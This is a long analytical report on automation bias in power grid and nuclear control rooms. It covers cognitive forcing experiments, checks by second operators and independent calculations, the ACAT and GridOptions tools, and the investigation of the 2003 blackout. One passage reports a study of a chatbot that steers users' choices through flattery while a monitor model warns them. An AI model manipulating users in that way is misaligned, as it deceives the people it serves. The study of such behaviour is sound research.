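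Participants worked without AI, with an AI recommendation shown at once, or with one of the cognitive forcing designs. The recommendation shown at once came with an explanation and, in one version, a confidence figure that appeared only when the AI was unsure. In the cognitive forcing designs, participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or had to click a button to see it. Each participant tried two of the conditions and answered 12 scored questions in each.

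| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient by a quarter. Agreement with wrong advice on the complete decision, which included the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so recording a judgment first was not clearly better than waiting 30 seconds. The confidence figure was also not significantly better than an explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people who used it did much worse than people who had no AI,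 even with cognitive forcing.

The improvement on wrong advice didn't raise overall accuracy, which suggests that people made worse use of correct advice. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so the averages imply that when it was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. That is a loss of about five percentage points, compared with a gain of 19 when the AI was wrong.

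That exchange would be bad for a tool that is right 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the same changes would prevent about 4 errors on wrong advice and cause about 49 on correct advice. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, cognitive forcing would reduce overall harm only when at least 21% of recommendations were wrong. At an error rate of 2%, following wrong advice would have to be about 13 times as harmful as departing from correct advice for cognitive forcing to help. That is plausible for an action that could cause load shedding, but not for a routine choice between two generators with similar prices. The estimate of errors on correct advice is rough, and trained operators might well make fewer.

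Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than designs that showed the advice immediately. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly so. Across all the designs, when the advice was wrong, people performed best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A utility that chooses a tool by asking operators which version they prefer could therefore easily reject the one that best protects them from wrong advice.

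Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who enjoy it less. In the first group, cognitive forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the second, the fall from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first improved significantly on the complete decision. It was also the only group that trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the alternatives. A utility that tests the method only on its keenest operators may therefore overestimate how much it would help their colleagues.

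### Mixed results since 2025

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a lighter method in which people had to complete part of the explanation themselves. The 264 participants in one study looked for the shortest path through a network, and the 210 in another corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work in which partial explanations reduced over-reliance less than full ones, so withholding information doesn't always make people think harder.

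*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which cognitive forcing failed. The 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example through flattery. In some groups, a separate AI model monitored the chatbot and warned participants about its tactics. Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the steered choices. A warning at the moment of the choice reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, their compliance did not differ significantly from that of people who received no warning.

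The designers suggest that writing the reply distracted people from examining the chatbot's message, although they didn't measure attention. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A chatbot that manipulates its users also differs from a grid tool that is sometimes wrong. But control room operators could similarly look less at the network if they concentrate on filling in a justification box. *Who Does What?* also notes that cognitive forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies, and mentions doctors' fatigue with alerts.

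*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test of recording a judgment first. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. In two experiments, with 80 and 77 people, they could ask for the AI's answer or a face-similarity score. Neither option made them more accurate overall than showing them the same information automatically.

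In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs of faces without the AI's advice, some with its answer visible from the start, and some by answering first and seeing the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Both forms of advice improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them, but they led to different errors. The table converts the results into shares of the AI's correct and wrong answers.

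| Final answer | Advice visible from the start | Own answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Matched the AI's wrong answer | 28% | 38% |

Participants handled disagreements with the AI fairly well. The reported figures imply that they switched to its answer in about 59% of cases when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. But in about 26% of all cases where the AI was wrong, participants had already made the same mistake. Because the AI agreed with them, they saw no advice and had no reason to reconsider. A control room tool that interrupts operators only when it disagrees with them would also fail to alert them to mistakes they share with it.

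### When both checks miss the same error

Kokje and colleagues' data also show that a person's mistakes and an AI's can be far from independent, even when the person answers first. Working alone, participants made mistakes in 10.6% of the cases that the AI got right and 25.6% of those it got wrong. If the mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 0.9% of all cases, but the actual figure was 1.9%, presumably because some pairs of faces were difficult for both.

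Two operators can share blind spots in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors in the invented control room look odd, and each operator catches 54% of these. The other 10 look completely normal and neither operator catches any. Each person still catches 27% of all errors, but together they catch

10 × (1 − 0.46 × 0.46) = 7.9,

compared with 9.3 if their misses were independent. Neither operator has relaxed or seen the other's answer. They have simply spent some of their effort on the same errors.

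The value of a second check depends on how often it catches what the first check missed. If the first catches a share f of all errors, and the second catches a share r of those that remain, the total share caught is

f + (1 − f) × r.

With f at 27%, a colleague who looks at the same screen and catches 10% of the remaining errors brings the total caught to 6.9, while someone who looks at different evidence and catches 40% of them brings it to 11.2. A utility should therefore choose a second checker as much for access to different information as for skill. A field crew that can see the actual position of a switch may be a better check on a given recommendation than the most experienced operator in the control room.

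A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards. In 1989, an engine exploded on a DC-10 airliner and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems, which were designed so that the aircraft could survive the loss of one. A faulty meter that feeds every screen in a control room can have a similar effect.

### A separate power-flow calculation

A power-flow calculation can check a recommendation without depending on anyone's attention. The software applies the recommended action to a copy of the current network model and calculates whether any line or voltage would exceed its limits, both immediately and after the next failure. Utilities already run this contingency analysis so often that one more run for each recommendation is realistic.

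If the calculation exposes 80% of the 20 errors in the invented control room, it catches 16, compared with 9.3 for two independent operators working with full effort. It also checks the thousandth recommendation as thoroughly as the first. But it finds only errors that its model can represent. It would expose a redispatch that relieves one line by overloading its neighbour, but, like ordinary contingency analysis, it would probably miss an action that sets off oscillations.

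It would also miss errors in data it shares with the tool, such as a breaker that the network model wrongly shows as closed, or an inaccurate forecast. If the forecast includes 500 megawatts of wind power that won't arrive, the tool might recommend too little generation, and a calculation that uses the same forecast won't show a shortage.

The 80% therefore depends on the kinds of errors the tool makes as well as on the calculation. Suppose the tool's developer fixes most of its bad choices of action, while a change in the network leaves more of the data out of date. If 12 of the 20 errors now come from data that the tool and the calculation share, the calculation can catch at most 8, even though it still works correctly. A second machine-learning model trained on the same history would be less independent than the calculation, since it would share the data and might also have learned the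 same wrong patterns.

A physical calculation checks the reasoning behind a recommendation, while a live meter or a call to a field crew checks the data. An operator who knows this can spend the available time checking the data. If operators still catch 27% of the errors that get past the calculation, they add about 1.1 to the 16 it catches. If they treat a passed calculation as proof that the recommendation is safe and catch only 9%, they add about 0.4. That loss is small while the calculation works well, but it grows when shared data cause more of the errors. If 12 errors get past the calculation, operators catch 3.2 of them at the higher rate and 1.1 at the lower.

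The calculation will also flag some correct recommendations. If it flags 2% of the 980 correct ones, operators will see about 20 mistaken flags a year along with 16 justified ones. Almost half of the flags are justified, so operators have a good reason to investigate each one. Checking about 36 flagged recommendations is a much better task for a person than looking for 20 errors among 1,000. The utility still has to decide whether a flag blocks the command or only displays a warning that a hurried operator can dismiss.

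### Time pressure and routine approval

A required check has to fit within the 15-minute limit. Software can run a power-flow calculation in that time, and the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would use only a thirtieth of it. A second operator might need all 15 minutes to work out a complete redispatch from scratch. A rough estimate recorded in advance, such as which line is overloaded and which generators should change output, would take less time and still expose some large errors.

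*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathologists' work, describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases that bias as ambiguous. But even if it doesn't, time pressure can prevent a check, because the second operator may be on the phone or handling another overload. A rule requiring the check therefore has to specify what happens if nobody completes it in time. Letting the command go ahead would remove the check in an emergency, while blocking the command could cause a delay that leads to a blackout.

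Operators can do some of the checking before an emergency. Two of them could independently check a load-shedding plan during a quiet period and store it. In an emergency, the operator would then only have to confirm that the network resembles the one in the plan. The plan may no longer fit if the network has changed.

Routine approval is harder to prevent, because it satisfies the rule. Skitka's "Verify" prompt made no difference, and a box marked "checked" might not either. Software could ask the reviewer to enter a reading from another display, which would at least make them open that display. But, as Bainbridge warned, people can copy down a number without noticing what it means. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would make the step less of a habit, but if the tool's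 own confidence selects the cases, the check will miss wrong recommendations that the tool rated with high confidence.

A utility can at least check its records for signs of routine approval. In the invented control room, about 7 of every 500 recommendations that reach a reviewer are wrong after one operator has checked them, so the chance that a run of 500 contains no errors is less than one in a thousand. A reviewer who has approved 500 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved some wrong ones, even if nobody can yet tell which.

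## Studies of professional operators in simulators and working control rooms

Most participants in the experiments on training, displays and required checks were students or online volunteers who had known the task for a few hours or days. A licensed reactor operator may have spent years with one plant, and a grid operator may know from memory which capacitor supports which town. If that knowledge makes operators less likely to follow wrong advice, the experiments overestimate error rates in control rooms, and remedies that helped students may do little for professionals.

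The aviation studies give some reason for doubt. Crews of professional pilots showed automation bias in NASA's simulator, and pilots given inaccurate information about icing performed worse than pilots with no aid. But pilots on approach have little time to check other evidence, so the question also needs studies of plant and grid operators.

### How experience changes the value of a check

In the earlier formula, a check pays when p × d × L is greater than c. An expert should find errors more often, which raises d, and faster, which lowers c. Suppose an expert's checks find 95% of errors and cost $150 each. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and acting on a wrong one costs $20,000, each check is worth an average of $380 (0.02 × 0.95 × $20,000), well above its cost.

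Although experience can make checking easier, it can also make it seem pointless, because experts estimate p from the errors they notice. A crew in the invented control room sees 200 recommendations a year. About four are wrong, and at the checking rate assumed earlier, the crew notices about one. An operator who divides that one error by all 200 recommendations will put the error rate at 0.5%, which makes a check seem worth only 95 dollars. Dividing by the 60 recommendations the crew checked would be right and gives about 1.7%, but few people keep track of that number.

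### Licensed crews and transparent automation

Nuclear power is a good industry for studying professional operators because its plants already need simulators. *Novices as models of expert operators* recounts that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require plant owners to have simulation facilities for operator tests and refresher training. A full-scope simulator reproduces the control room and the behaviour of the whole plant, so researchers can give a licensed crew a realistic failure without putting anyone at risk.

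Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments testing "automation transparency", the principle that operators should be able to see on the screen the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, current activities and effects.

In two of the experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It consisted of five kinds of device:

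- An interlock prevents an action that would be unsafe in the plant's current state.
- A controller regulates a value such as a temperature or a pressure.
- A limitation keeps the plant within its normal operating values.
- A protection does the same for values that are critical to safety.
- An automatic program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

Operators normally cannot see much of this. If a valve does not open on command, an operator may suspect that it is broken even though an interlock is holding it shut. A transparent display would show the active interlock beside the valve.

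Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in the first two experiments. In the third, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures by itself, and separate displays presented it as an agent with its own activities. The benefits did not appear there, and Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the transparency principle extends to this kind of automation.

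A tool that recommends redispatch is more like an automated procedure than an interlock, so the evidence for transparency is weakest for the tools that grid operators are now being offered. One possible reason for the missing benefit with agents is that crews have to follow an agent's goals and next steps as well as the plant, while an interlock's status is a single fact they can use at once. The experiments can't confirm this, because the displays changed along with the type of automation. The missing benefit also doesn't prove that no display could help with an agent.

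The two successful experiments also provide little direct evidence about automation bias, because an interlock acts without giving advice that a crew could accept or reject. They do support the idea that experts benefit from seeing automation that would otherwise be hidden, since even people who know a plant well can't allow for a device if they don't know it is active.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, point out that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. Human factors specialists use it for automation whose workings people can see. In remote control and computer networking, a transparent system is one so well designed that the user doesn't notice it. A utility that orders a "transparent" forecasting tool should say which kind it wants.

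The same report reviews tests of the most ambitious model of the see-into kind, which US military researchers developed for people working with software agents. More information about the agent sometimes improved performance, as the model predicted, and sometimes didn't. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment found no effect on people's awareness of the situation. The designers had also displayed different information for the same level of the model, so it is hard to know exactly what they tested. Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to treat the model as validated.

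### Whether automation leaves experts out of the loop

Bainbridge expected operators to lose track of the current state of an automated process, which human factors researchers call being out of the loop. In the more specific "lumberjack" model, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, more automation improves routine performance and tends to reduce workload, but people understand the situation less well and perform worse when the automation fails.

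Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four nuclear simulator studies and did not find this pattern. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power while operators helped it with system failures. The operators had no experience of automation that ran the whole plant, so they should have been easy to catch out. The researchers looked for lapses in several sources:

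- measures of the operators' awareness and task performance
- buttons that a process expert pressed when a crew seemed to lose the thread
- video recordings and simulator logs
- interviews after the scenarios

This search found 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. The researchers then had experts examine the 17 more closely and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

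Two experiments from 2002 compared degrees of procedure automation. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation did not significantly affect awareness, workload or performance after a failure. In the second, contrary to the prediction, awareness improved as automation increased.

These results are weaker than they may sound. The statistics for the first experiment fit a sample of only six people, if each worked at all three levels of automation, and a sample that small could detect only a very large effect. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. They also note that participants worked individually and didn't have to use the automated procedures. By the same reasoning, the second experiment apparently had 22 participants, but critics could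 object that differences between its scenarios hid the effects of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that very similar methods have detected expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalyzed a 1998 study in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They tried to reproduce the sorting by counting how often and how long the automatic devices were active and how much the operators did by hand, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used. So even if a laboratory study shows that errors rise between a "low" and a "high" level of automation, a utility may have no sound way to tell which level its own control room is at.

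In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have shown "little utility in predicting performance outcomes". This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of how professionals will behave, including optimistic ones.

The four studies mainly concern how well people follow the process and step in after a failure, so their results aren't a reason to think that professionals resist wrong advice. An operator may take over smoothly when automation stops with an alarm and still carry out a wrong recommendation that looks like all the others.

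### ACAT and a single expert

The most detailed study from the power grid concerns the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which PNNL developed. ACAT recommends how to deal with the violations that contingency analysis finds. An algorithm compares the current pattern of demand and generation with stable states of the grid and works out a series of steps to reach one of them. A neural network trained on many simulated cases then checks whether those steps would cause new violations. The result appears on a large monitor as a list of substations and actions.

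Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT with one participant in PNNL's replica of a utility control room. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, appear to describe the same trial and participant. The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time operations. He had not used the test network, its operating manual or ACAT before.

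After a day that included training, he worked through seven scenarios over two more days, with and without ACAT. He never saw the same scenario twice in one day. A chest harness recorded his heartbeat, because the interval between beats tends to vary less when mental work is harder. After each trial he filled in questionnaires about his workload and his trust in either ACAT or the written procedures, and the researchers interviewed him.

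In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure. His average ratings in these scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. In the first scenario, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as the procedures', but his ratings of ACAT fell quickly as he used it.

The workload results were inconsistent. Heartbeat measures suggested that mental work was harder with ACAT in three scenarios and easier in one, and were mixed in the others. The questionnaires showed little difference overall, but the participant rated the work as more demanding with ACAT in the one scenario where his heartbeat suggested it was easier.

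He said interpreting ACAT's output took longer than solving the problem without it. The table gives his solution times, apparently in seconds, for five scenarios. It omits scenarios where he repeated a remembered solution and those where Wenskovitch and colleagues do not report which version he tried first.

| Scenario | Tried first | Without ACAT | With ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse | With ACAT | 605 | 721 |
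| Lost line, possible blackout | With ACAT | 560 | 746 |
| Lost line, overloads elsewhere | With ACAT | 417 | 630 |
| Lost transformer, voltage collapse | With ACAT | 289 | 148 |
| Lost transformer, overload and low generation | Without ACAT | 468 | 918 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the five. In three of those, though, he used ACAT first and had already solved the problem when he worked without it, so practice could explain the difference. The last row is better evidence that ACAT slowed him down, since he took almost twice as long with it on a problem he had already solved. Across all the trials, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

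One of ACAT's simple faults was that it identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every recommendation before he could judge it. This raised c in the formula for someone whose knowledge should have kept it low. A single participant is enough to discover a fault like this, and the researchers could report it directly to the developers.

ACAT also recommended load shedding too often, and the operator solved every scenario without it. This is the closest the trial came to testing commission errors, and expertise seems to have helped. But load shedding is a last resort, so operators can easily recognize advice to use it too early as wrong. A redispatch based on a stale meter reading would look normal. The researchers did not plant errors of that sort, and one person's choices couldn't show how often other operators would follow them.

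The engineer's low trust in ACAT doesn't settle the matter either, since Skitka's students followed wrong directions from an aid they underrated. He had time to distrust ACAT because each trial lasted about ten minutes and he had nothing else to do. He might trust a later version that used substation names and recommended load shedding less often, and its errors might be less obvious.

In the voltage collapse scenario caused by a lost transformer, the expert made an error that did not come from the software. Using ACAT, he found a set of actions that removed every violation in the practice model. In the simulated live system, he left out the switching of a reactor, a coil that lowers the voltage, because he was very confident that fewer actions would be enough, and violations remained. A rule requiring the live commands to match the tested plan, or requiring the software to retest any change,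 would have caught the error. The scenario was also the only one in the table that he finished faster with ACAT.

In *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) attribute distrust of new tools to products that created false alarms, needed extra work and reached the control room before anyone had involved the operators. They also warn about excessive trust, and describe complacency as "not a problem until automation fails". Their slides use "automation bias" to mean an algorithm's own tendency to favour certain actions. The phrase may therefore have nothing to do with the operator when it appears in a grid document.

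### GridOptions and a choice of plans

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software in service at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid. The software helps operators relieve the following day's line overloads by changing how lines connect inside substations. Opening a switch called a busbar coupler can split a substation into two points on the network and push power onto other routes. Such switching costs almost nothing compared with redispatch, but there are far too many possible combinations to examine by hand.

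The first version covers part of the 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations. It finds plans in several steps:

1. A fast, approximate calculation estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement and every hour of the day, with all equipment working and after each single failure.
2. A filter keeps arrangements that stay within limits for as many hours as possible.
3. An optimiser links these into plans for the whole day, giving different weights to low line loadings, few switching operations and simple arrangements.
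4. Another filter groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 that do well in different ways.
5. The commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations recalculates the flows for these plans in full.

Operators then see a table with one or more rows for each plan, showing the highest loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each hour. Yellow and red mark hours above warning levels. Operators can open a plan to see the result of each possible failure, and they choose which plan to use, if any. Relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

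Viebahn and colleagues found that new plans every day would take too long to calculate and could overload the operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it. The first deployed version therefore tests the same shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The developers update the list less often, for instance once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. This is a kind of training built into the tool, since operators get to know a few plans well.

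Offering several plans could plausibly reduce over-reliance. An operator can accept a single recommendation without thinking about alternatives, but has to compare at least two rows in a table of plans. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) state that GridOptions mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. They present no measurements to support this, and their co-author Viebahn helped develop the tool. They also write that the current version does not directly address trust and still needs ways to quantify uncertainty and reliability. Viebahn and colleagues report improvements in line loading and describe how they won operators' acceptance, but they do not report how operators respond when the tool's results are wrong.

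The effect may be smaller than the claim suggests, because every row in the table depends on the same forecast and the same model of the network. Suppose the best-looking plan would fail on 20 days a year, 12 because of a wrong forecast and 8 because of a weakness in that plan. Comparing plans could help the operator on at most 8 of those 20 days, unless another plan happened to leave enough spare capacity to survive the forecast error. The final recalculation uses the same forecast, so it can't expose that error either.

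Operators can also over-rely on the table itself, for example by always picking the row with no red cells without weighing evidence from outside the tool. TenneT could test for this in an exercise by giving operators a shortlist in which the best-looking plan conflicts with a field report, such as one of a stuck coupler. Giving half the operators a single recommendation for the same problem would show whether offering a choice of plans makes any difference.

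Operators can make checks more easily here than in an emergency because they use the tool the evening before, when they can wait about an hour for results and have no 15-minute limit. Success under those conditions wouldn't show that a table of plans works during a disturbance.

Operators' knowledge has also improved this sort of software before it reaches the control room. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), a team partly from TenneT and the grid operator Elia, showed network arrangements to an operator and asked whether the operator would switch to them and, if not, why. They turned the answers into rules for the optimiser. This uses expertise when there is no pressure to decide. It also stops the tool making the mistakes that operators recognise most easily, so those left for the control room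 may be harder to see.

### Believing that one would notice

In a 2024 NERC survey, 53% of the 47 industry respondents (about 25 people) agreed or strongly agreed that they would know when an AI tool was giving a bad answer. Even if the respondents were a random sample of a larger group, the true share in that group could easily be anywhere from 39% to 67%.

The figure measures confidence, and confidence about catching errors is unusually hard to correct through experience, because people remember the errors they caught but don't learn of the ones they missed unless somebody later traces a problem back to the tool. If a crew in the invented control room catches one of the four wrong recommendations it receives each year and never hears about the other three, its members could honestly say that they always notice, because they have caught every error they know of.

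Few people on the grid side could have had much practice of this kind in 2024, when Anderson and colleagues found that utilities had deployed few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis. Even respondents with long control room careers would mostly have been predicting how they would handle an unfamiliar type of error.

A test of detection would give the same people a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, along with their usual displays. Comparing each person's score with their answer to the survey question would show whether the confident half is better at spotting the wrong recommendations. If it isn't, a utility that lets experienced operators skip checks because they "would know" is exempting the wrong people.

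### Measuring automation bias in service

None of these grid studies measured how often operators on shift follow wrong advice. To measure this, a utility would need to record each recommendation, the operator's response, and the other evidence available at the time. It would then have to determine which recommendations were wrong.

Measuring the share of errors that a crew misses is slow in a working control room because errors are rare. In the invented control room, the crew misses 14.6 of the 20 wrong recommendations each year, or 73%. Estimating that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 76 wrong recommendations, or nearly four years of operation. Ten similar control rooms could collect as many in five months if they pooled their records. Planting errors in a simulator can produce the same number in days, but the crew knows it is in a simulator and probably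 expects something to go wrong.

Omission errors are even harder to study because there is no recommendation to record. Someone would have to look for problems the tool failed to report and then determine whether the operators could have seen them on another screen.

GridOptions could supply part of what a field study needs. Its developers propose recalculating past plans with real-time data from the day itself, because the forecasts made the evening before are usually flawed. They intend this to test the plans, but it would also identify evenings when a plan wrongly looked safe. With a record of which plan the operators chose and which displays they opened first, TenneT could begin to see whether they choose differently on those evenings.

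## What accident investigations blamed and what they recommended

Accident investigations provide some of the evidence such a field study would need, but only for cases that ended badly. Investigators reconstruct what a tool displayed, what other evidence reached the operators and what the operators did next. The most useful case for grid control rooms is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The tool that failed was an ordinary alarm system, which did not give operators advice.

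### How the alarms failed unnoticed

The blackout started in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's operators at 14:14. The alarm software then apparently stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate readings, which the operators could still find on their screens if they searched. But FirstEnergy had no alarm to alert them when the alarm system itself stopped.

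At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last reading. The computers paged the support staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. The alarms still weren't working, but the staff didn't ask the operators about them.

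The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was healthy, which is an omission error. Between 15:05 and 15:41 they lost three major lines, each after it touched an overgrown tree. People outside the control room kept calling with reports that didn't fit a healthy network.

| Time | Outside report | Reaction in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP asked about a shared line that had briefly disconnected | Operators had seen nothing, and later dropped the matter |
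| 15:19 | AEP said that its equipment confirmed the event | An operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no apparent problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances | Operators suspected a fault on someone else's network |
| 15:36 | MISO, the reliability coordinator, warned of a possible overload | FirstEnergy later said this led it to discover the first lost line, but investigators found no record of that |
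| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew reported a fault, but named the wrong line | An operator could see power flowing on the line they named |
| 15:56 | PJM reported a dangerous overload on a fourth line | Operators couldn't confirm it, and thought AEP had lost equipment |

At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, one operator told the support staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating. The fourth line disconnected at 16:05:57, and failures spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of the area's total, before then could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't try to do it manually.

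### Which faults training could have corrected

FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job. They had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training for one. The task force lists infrequent practice in handling emergencies and recognising bad data among the reasons they failed to share information. An exercise in which alarms fail while neighbouring operators call in would have resembled the practice that helped students in Bahner and colleagues' study notice faults their aid had missed.

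Simply telling the operators that alarms can fail would probably have achieved less. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, and one employee with operator experience told investigators that this failure hadn't surprised him. The students in Skitka's experiment also missed events, even though they knew their aid could make mistakes.

The table below sorts the main faults by what might have corrected them. The facts come from the task force, but the judgments about training are mine where nobody tested them.

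| Fault | Could training have corrected it? | What else could have? |
|---|---|---|
| The alarms stopped without any sign | Only partly, by teaching operators to distrust a long silence | A warning that appears when the alarm software stops |
| Support staff didn't check that the alarms were back | Yes | A required test alarm after every restart |
| Operators discounted AEP's calls | Yes | A wall map showing which lines were out |
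| Operators rarely shared what callers told them | Yes | A shared electronic log instead of separate handwritten ones |
| Nobody ran a contingency analysis after a power plant failed at 13:31 | Yes | An analysis that runs automatically |
| Nobody cut off customers to relieve the lines | Yes, if operators understood the danger | Automatic load shedding |

Training could have helped with most of these faults, but the first one made several of the others more likely. If the software had sent itself a test alarm every minute and turned the screen red when none arrived, the operators would have known by about 14:15 that alarms had failed, 50 minutes before they lost the first line. A well-trained operator who took AEP's first call seriously would have had 33 minutes. Either warning might have been enough, but the red screen wouldn't have depended on AEP calling.

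However, a red screen wouldn't have shown the operators what to do next. Without alarms, they would have had to scan many separate displays repeatedly, and they needed practice to do that well. The screen also wouldn't have corrected the missing contingency analysis, which was due before the alarms failed. FirstEnergy had had trouble with the automatic version of the analysis since 1995, so its staff underused the tool, running it by hand when they had questions about the network.

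The task force considered the lack of information sharing the most critical reason for the delay in putting the clues together. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it could matter so much. Suppose an operator believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms have silently failed, and that a puzzling call is 25 times as likely if they have. If the calls are independent, the odds of a failure after n calls are

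(1 / 999) × 25ⁿ.

After one call, the chance of an alarm failure is only 2.4%, so an operator could reasonably dismiss the call. The chance rises to 38% after two calls and 94% after three. If three operators take one call each and don't mention it, they may all conclude that the alarms are working, even though their three calls together are nearly conclusive evidence of a failure. Training can encourage operators to speak up, but a shared log would show everyone all three calls.

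### What the task force recommended

The task force asked for better training and certification of grid operators, according to *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* in the trade publication ACHR News (2004). This addressed a gap in certification. All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved held NERC certificates, but certification covered basic operations and offered little on emergencies.

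For operators' tools, the task force went back to the recommendations that followed earlier blackouts. These included:

- displays that immediately show changes in major equipment, both on the operator's own network and on neighbouring ones
- a control room board showing line loadings and outages as they change
- live information on how much more each generator can do to support the voltage
- backup power for the communications that carry this information

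The earlier investigators had also suggested considering automatic load shedding when the voltage falls, which works even if the operators have misunderstood the situation.

The task force made separate recommendations for the operators' failure to understand what callers were telling them and for FirstEnergy's lack of a wall map, so it didn't treat training as a substitute for better displays. But recommendations can achieve little. FirstEnergy still had no wall map in 2003, although many other control rooms did. NERC, whose standards were not yet mandatory, had no effective way to track whether anyone had carried out the recommendations from past investigations.

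One of those earlier cases partly supports training through experience. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and set off a blackout that affected two million people in the West. Similar conditions arose the next day, but an operator cut off some customers by hand as the voltage began to collapse, and the disturbance did not spread. Having seen the same failure a day earlier presumably helped. The operator could also see the voltage falling, which would have been much harder for FirstEnergy's operators, who had no alarms and slow screens.

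### How a review of 37 accidents divided the causes

Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, reviewed 37 accidents for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. About half involved aircraft, and the rest involved other settings such as ships, chemical plants and hospitals. They concluded that the problem in almost every case was poor design of the human-machine system. But they used "design" broadly, and traced most of the accidents to simple oversights in hardware, software, procedures or training.

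| Kind of cause | Example from the review |
|---|---|
| Design | An airliner's automatic throttle stopped controlling its speed, and the only signs were a green indicator that turned amber and a light that went out |
| Procedures | US forces shot down two of their own helicopters over Iraq, after two controllers each thought the other was tracking them |
| Management | A ferry left port with its bow doors open, under lax management on board and ashore |
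| Training | A private pilot with no instrument rating took off into cloud, apparently relying on satellite navigation |

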